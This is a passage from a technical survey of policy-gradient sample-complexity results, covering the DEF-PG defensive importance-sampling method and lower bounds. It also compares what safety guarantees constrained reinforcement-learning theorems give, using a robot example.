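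Restricting the parameters to a compact set, as Ni and Kamgarpour suggest, keeps $\mu_F$ fixed, so the exponent stays at 6. However, the restriction introduces a bias that more data cannot remove, which is 0.45 for the unconstrained robot with its 0.05 limit on action probabilities. The bias arises because the best allowed policy lies at the edge of the set, where the gradient does not vanish. It is separate from the transfer error, which remains zero for a softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair.

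The fixed constant can also be small. The allowed policies include one under which a robot leaves the dock with probability 0.05 and the aisle with probability 0.95. The robot then spends only 4.5 per cent of its time in the aisle, so the policy's smallest eigenvalue is 0.0043, and $\mu_F^{-7}$ is about $4\times10^{16}$.

A user might lower the limit along with the target to remove the bias. For a limit of $p$, the bias is $9p$, but the worst eigenvalue is about $1.8p^2$. The Fisher constant then shrinks like $\bar\varepsilon^2$, and the same calculation gives an exponent of 20. This exponent is worse than 13 because the constant now covers every allowed policy, including ones that rarely reach the aisle.

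### Removing an assumption without losing the rate

A theorem with fewer assumptions need not have a worse rate. In *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026) study problems without constraints and look for a policy whose gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$. Their rates are not directly comparable with the ones above, where $\varepsilon$ measures a shortfall in value.

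The basic method, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient from fresh trajectories before each update. It takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates with $1/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories each, or $1/\varepsilon^4$ in total. Variance-reduced methods save data by estimating how much the gradient has changed. If $v_t$ is the current estimate, most updates use

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\hat g(\theta_{t+1})-\hat g(\theta_t),$$

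where both new estimates come from the same trajectory. When the two policies are close, most of the random error cancels. An occasional large batch replaces $v_t$ altogether, so that errors do not accumulate.

Each trajectory comes from only one policy, so the learner has to reweight it to estimate another policy's gradient. The importance weight is the trajectory's probability under that other policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, leaving a product of ratios of action probabilities. Most earlier proofs of a $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate assume that the variance of this weight stays below some constant. Paczolay and colleagues state the assumption for every pair of policies in the class, although the algorithm compares only successive ones.

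Even the robot example violates this assumption. Suppose the robot collects data by crossing with probability 1/2 in both states, and the learner evaluates a policy that crosses with probability $q$. Each step multiplies the expected squared weight by $1+4(q-\tfrac12)^2$. Paczolay and colleagues end each trajectory with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, which leaves the expected return unchanged. For $\gamma=0.9$, the variance of the weight is therefore infinite once $q$ reaches 2/3. In their own example, a one-step problem with Gaussian policies, the variance is infinite when the evaluated policy's standard deviation is at least 1.41 times that of the policy collecting the data.

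Their algorithm, DEF-PG, avoids the problem with defensive importance sampling. Before each trajectory, the learner flips a coin to decide whether to run the new policy or the previous one. It then divides by the probability of the trajectory under this mixture:

$$\omega(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau\,|\,\theta_{t+1})}{\tfrac12\,p(\tau\,|\,\theta_{t+1})+\tfrac12\,p(\tau\,|\,\theta_t)}\le 2.$$

The variance of this weight is at most 1 for any two policies, including the pair that gave the robot an infinite variance. The coin can be biased, but a fair one minimises the bound.

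The rate requires bounded weights, and the difference between the two gradient estimates must also shrink as the policies get closer. Paczolay and colleagues prove that the mean square of this difference is at most a constant times $\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|^2$. With this bound, the learner takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ updates and averages about two trajectories per update, including the occasional large batches.

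DEF-PG's better exponent doesn't come with a much larger constant either. For softmax policies with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the formulas give a main term of about $1.1\times10^7/\varepsilon^3$ for DEF-PG and $4.8\times10^7/\varepsilon^4$ for REINFORCE, leaving out numerical factors. These figures use $\sqrt2$ as the bound on the length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ and 1 as the bound on how fast it changes. A user can compute all the quantities in these terms before the run.

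The theorem still has conditions on the whole policy class. $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ must have bounded length and, on average, change smoothly with the parameters. Paczolay and colleagues note that the bound generally fails for Gaussian policies, so the theorem does not cover the Gaussian example they use to show why the old assumption is unrealistic. For softmax policies, an earlier method had already reached $1/\varepsilon^3$ without that assumption by truncating gradients, so the new method improves on it by being simpler and covering more policy classes.

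Removing the assumption had little effect on the convergence rate because the learner could easily get the missing information by running the previous policy again. N-PG-IGT, a 2023 method that Paczolay and colleagues discuss, uses neither importance weights nor second derivatives, but it needs $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ trajectories to find a point with a small gradient. Ju and Lan's tabular theorem keeps the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate under a weaker exploration assumption, but with a problem-dependent constant that can be enormous.

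### What the lower bounds cover

Paczolay and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ for a learner that queries one policy at a time and $1/\varepsilon^3$ for one that can query two policies with shared randomness. Both match the upper bounds, but in a restricted setting where the learner picks policy parameters and receives only the rewards and the vectors $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, not the states, actions or action probabilities. The rewards in this setting may also depend directly on the policy parameters.

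The proof embeds a known hard optimisation problem in a decision problem. In the first step, the policy draws an action from a Gaussian distribution with mean $f(\theta,Z)$, where $Z$ is random and hidden. The reward is the action minus this mean, which is just the noise $\xi$. The accompanying vector is $\xi\,\nabla f(\theta,Z)$, so dividing it by the reward gives one noisy gradient. A second reward makes the policy's expected return equal to the average of $f$ over $Z$. Finding a flat point of the return is then as hard as finding a flat point of this average from noisy gradients, a problem for which Arjevani and colleagues had proved lower bounds.

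A normal learner sees its own actions and can compute their probabilities under any policy. DEF-PG uses this to get two related estimates from a trajectory produced by a single policy. The $1/\varepsilon^4$ bound therefore does not apply to every learner that runs one policy at a time. Paczolay and colleagues leave open whether either bound holds in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the rewards cannot depend on the policy parameters.

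### When the proof fails and when the algorithm fails

If an assumption is false, the theorem no longer applies, but the algorithm may still work. The earlier one-step problem, in which the good action pays 1 and the bad one 0, shows how different the two kinds of failure can be. If a softmax policy picks the good action with probability $p$, the shortfall is $1-p$, the gradient has length $\sqrt2\,p(1-p)$, and the Fisher constant is $2p(1-p)$. The inequality from the section on exploration conditions then gives

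$$1-p\ \le\ \frac{M_g}{\mu_F}\,\|\nabla V\|=\frac{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2\,p(1-p)}{2p(1-p)}=1.$$

This holds for every $p$ but is useless, since no policy can fall short by more than 1. At $p=0.99$, the gradient has length 0.014 and the true shortfall is 0.01, so a small gradient still indicates a good policy even though the proof fails. At $p=0.01$, the gradient has the same length but the shortfall is 0.99. A learner that stops when the gradient is small would return a bad policy, and one that continues would improve very slowly. The Fisher constant is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell a harmless violation from a harmful one.

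The variance of the importance weights is unbounded over the robot's policy class, so the older proofs do not apply. But if an update changes the crossing probability from 0.50 to 0.51, the variance is only 0.004. An older variance-reduced method could therefore work well on this robot as long as its updates stay small, even though its theorem falsely assumes that the variance is bounded over the whole class.

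Showing that an algorithm itself fails requires constructing a problem on which it fails, as Li and colleagues did for plain softmax gradients. A very large upper bound is not enough. Without their constraint qualification, Ni and Kamgarpour's upper bound is on the order of $e^{2/\eta}$ updates with $e^{4/\eta}$ trajectories each. At $\eta=0.1$ that is about $10^{26}$ trajectories, compared with the million that $\eta^{-6}$ gives, and the result bounds only the average shortfall over the policy iterates. It does not prove that the log-barrier method needs $10^{26}$ trajectories.

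The effect of a false assumption also depends on where the proof uses it. The log-barrier analysis uses the Fisher and transfer-error conditions only to prove near-optimality. Its safety proof relies on bounded derivatives, a safe start and the constraint qualification. A softmax policy that becomes nearly deterministic can therefore lose its optimality guarantee but keep its safety guarantee. In the primal-dual proofs, the same inequality bounds both the shortfall and the violation, so a large transfer error weakens both bounds.

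A wrong guess for a constant can also leave the learner with too little data for the proof without leading to an unsafe update. The log-barrier batch size is proportional to $\ell^{-4m}$, where $\ell$ is the slope in the constraint qualification and $m$ is the number of constraints. With two constraints, a user who overestimates $\ell$ by a factor of 2 collects only 1/256 of the trajectories the proof requires. But the learner still computes each step size from confidence bounds, which do not involve $\ell$. With so few trajectories, it may be unable to confirm that a constraint value is positive. The formula then gives no valid step, and the learner can stop or collect more data.

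### The main theorems compared

The table leaves out logarithms and approximation errors. A condition marked "exists" applies to at least one policy, "every" to the whole class, and "visited" to the policy iterates.

| Result | Rate | Data access | Policy guaranteed | Assumption and quantifier | Constant known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Lan, tabular | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples | Single stream | Final policy | An optimal policy explores (exists) | No, but it does not depend on the run |
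| Paczolay and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ trajectories, for a small gradient | Episodes with resets | Randomly chosen iterate | Bounded, smooth $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ (every) | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps | Single stream | Average over the run | Ergodicity, Fisher, features (every) | Rarely |
| RPG-PD with features | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ samples | Simulator | Final policy | Slater (exists), small estimation errors (visited) | No |
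| Bai and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories | Repeated runs from sampled states | Average over iterates | Slater (exists), Fisher and transfer error (every) | Rarely |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples | Episodes with resets | All iterates for safety, final policy for reward | Known safe start, constraint qualification and Fisher (every feasible policy) | Rarely |
| Vaswani and colleagues, strict | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples | Simulator | Returned mixture | Slater (exists) | Yes, once the learner has estimated the margin |
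| Liu, Li and Yang, strict | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes | Episodes with resets | Returned mixture | Slater (exists) | Yes, given a lower bound on the margin |
| DOPE | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes | Episodes with resets | Every policy the learner runs | One known safe policy with known cost (exists) | Yes |

The phrase "provably safe" would mean something different in almost every row. It would be wrong for Ju and Lan's theorem and for DEF-PG because neither includes a constraint, so a learner could satisfy either theorem while spending all its time among people.

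Under Xu and colleagues' theorem, the claim would mean that the average violation over a long run becomes small, up to approximation errors, and under Bai and colleagues' theorem, that this average is zero. Both guarantees could hold even if a user watched the robot exceed its limit for hours. RPG-PD supports a claim only about the policy deployed after training, which may violate the constraint by up to the chosen tolerance.

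The strict results of Vaswani and colleagues and of Liu, Li and Yang apply to the returned mixture as a whole. Liu, Li and Yang's learner acts in real episodes, so it can cause harm while learning, and their result does not establish how much.

Only the log-barrier method and DOPE support a claim about every policy used in training. For DOPE, the claim depends on the known safe policy's expected cost, which the user can measure in advance. The full theorem for the log barrier also depends on the slope $\ell$, and the user has to choose the batch size before knowing $\ell$.
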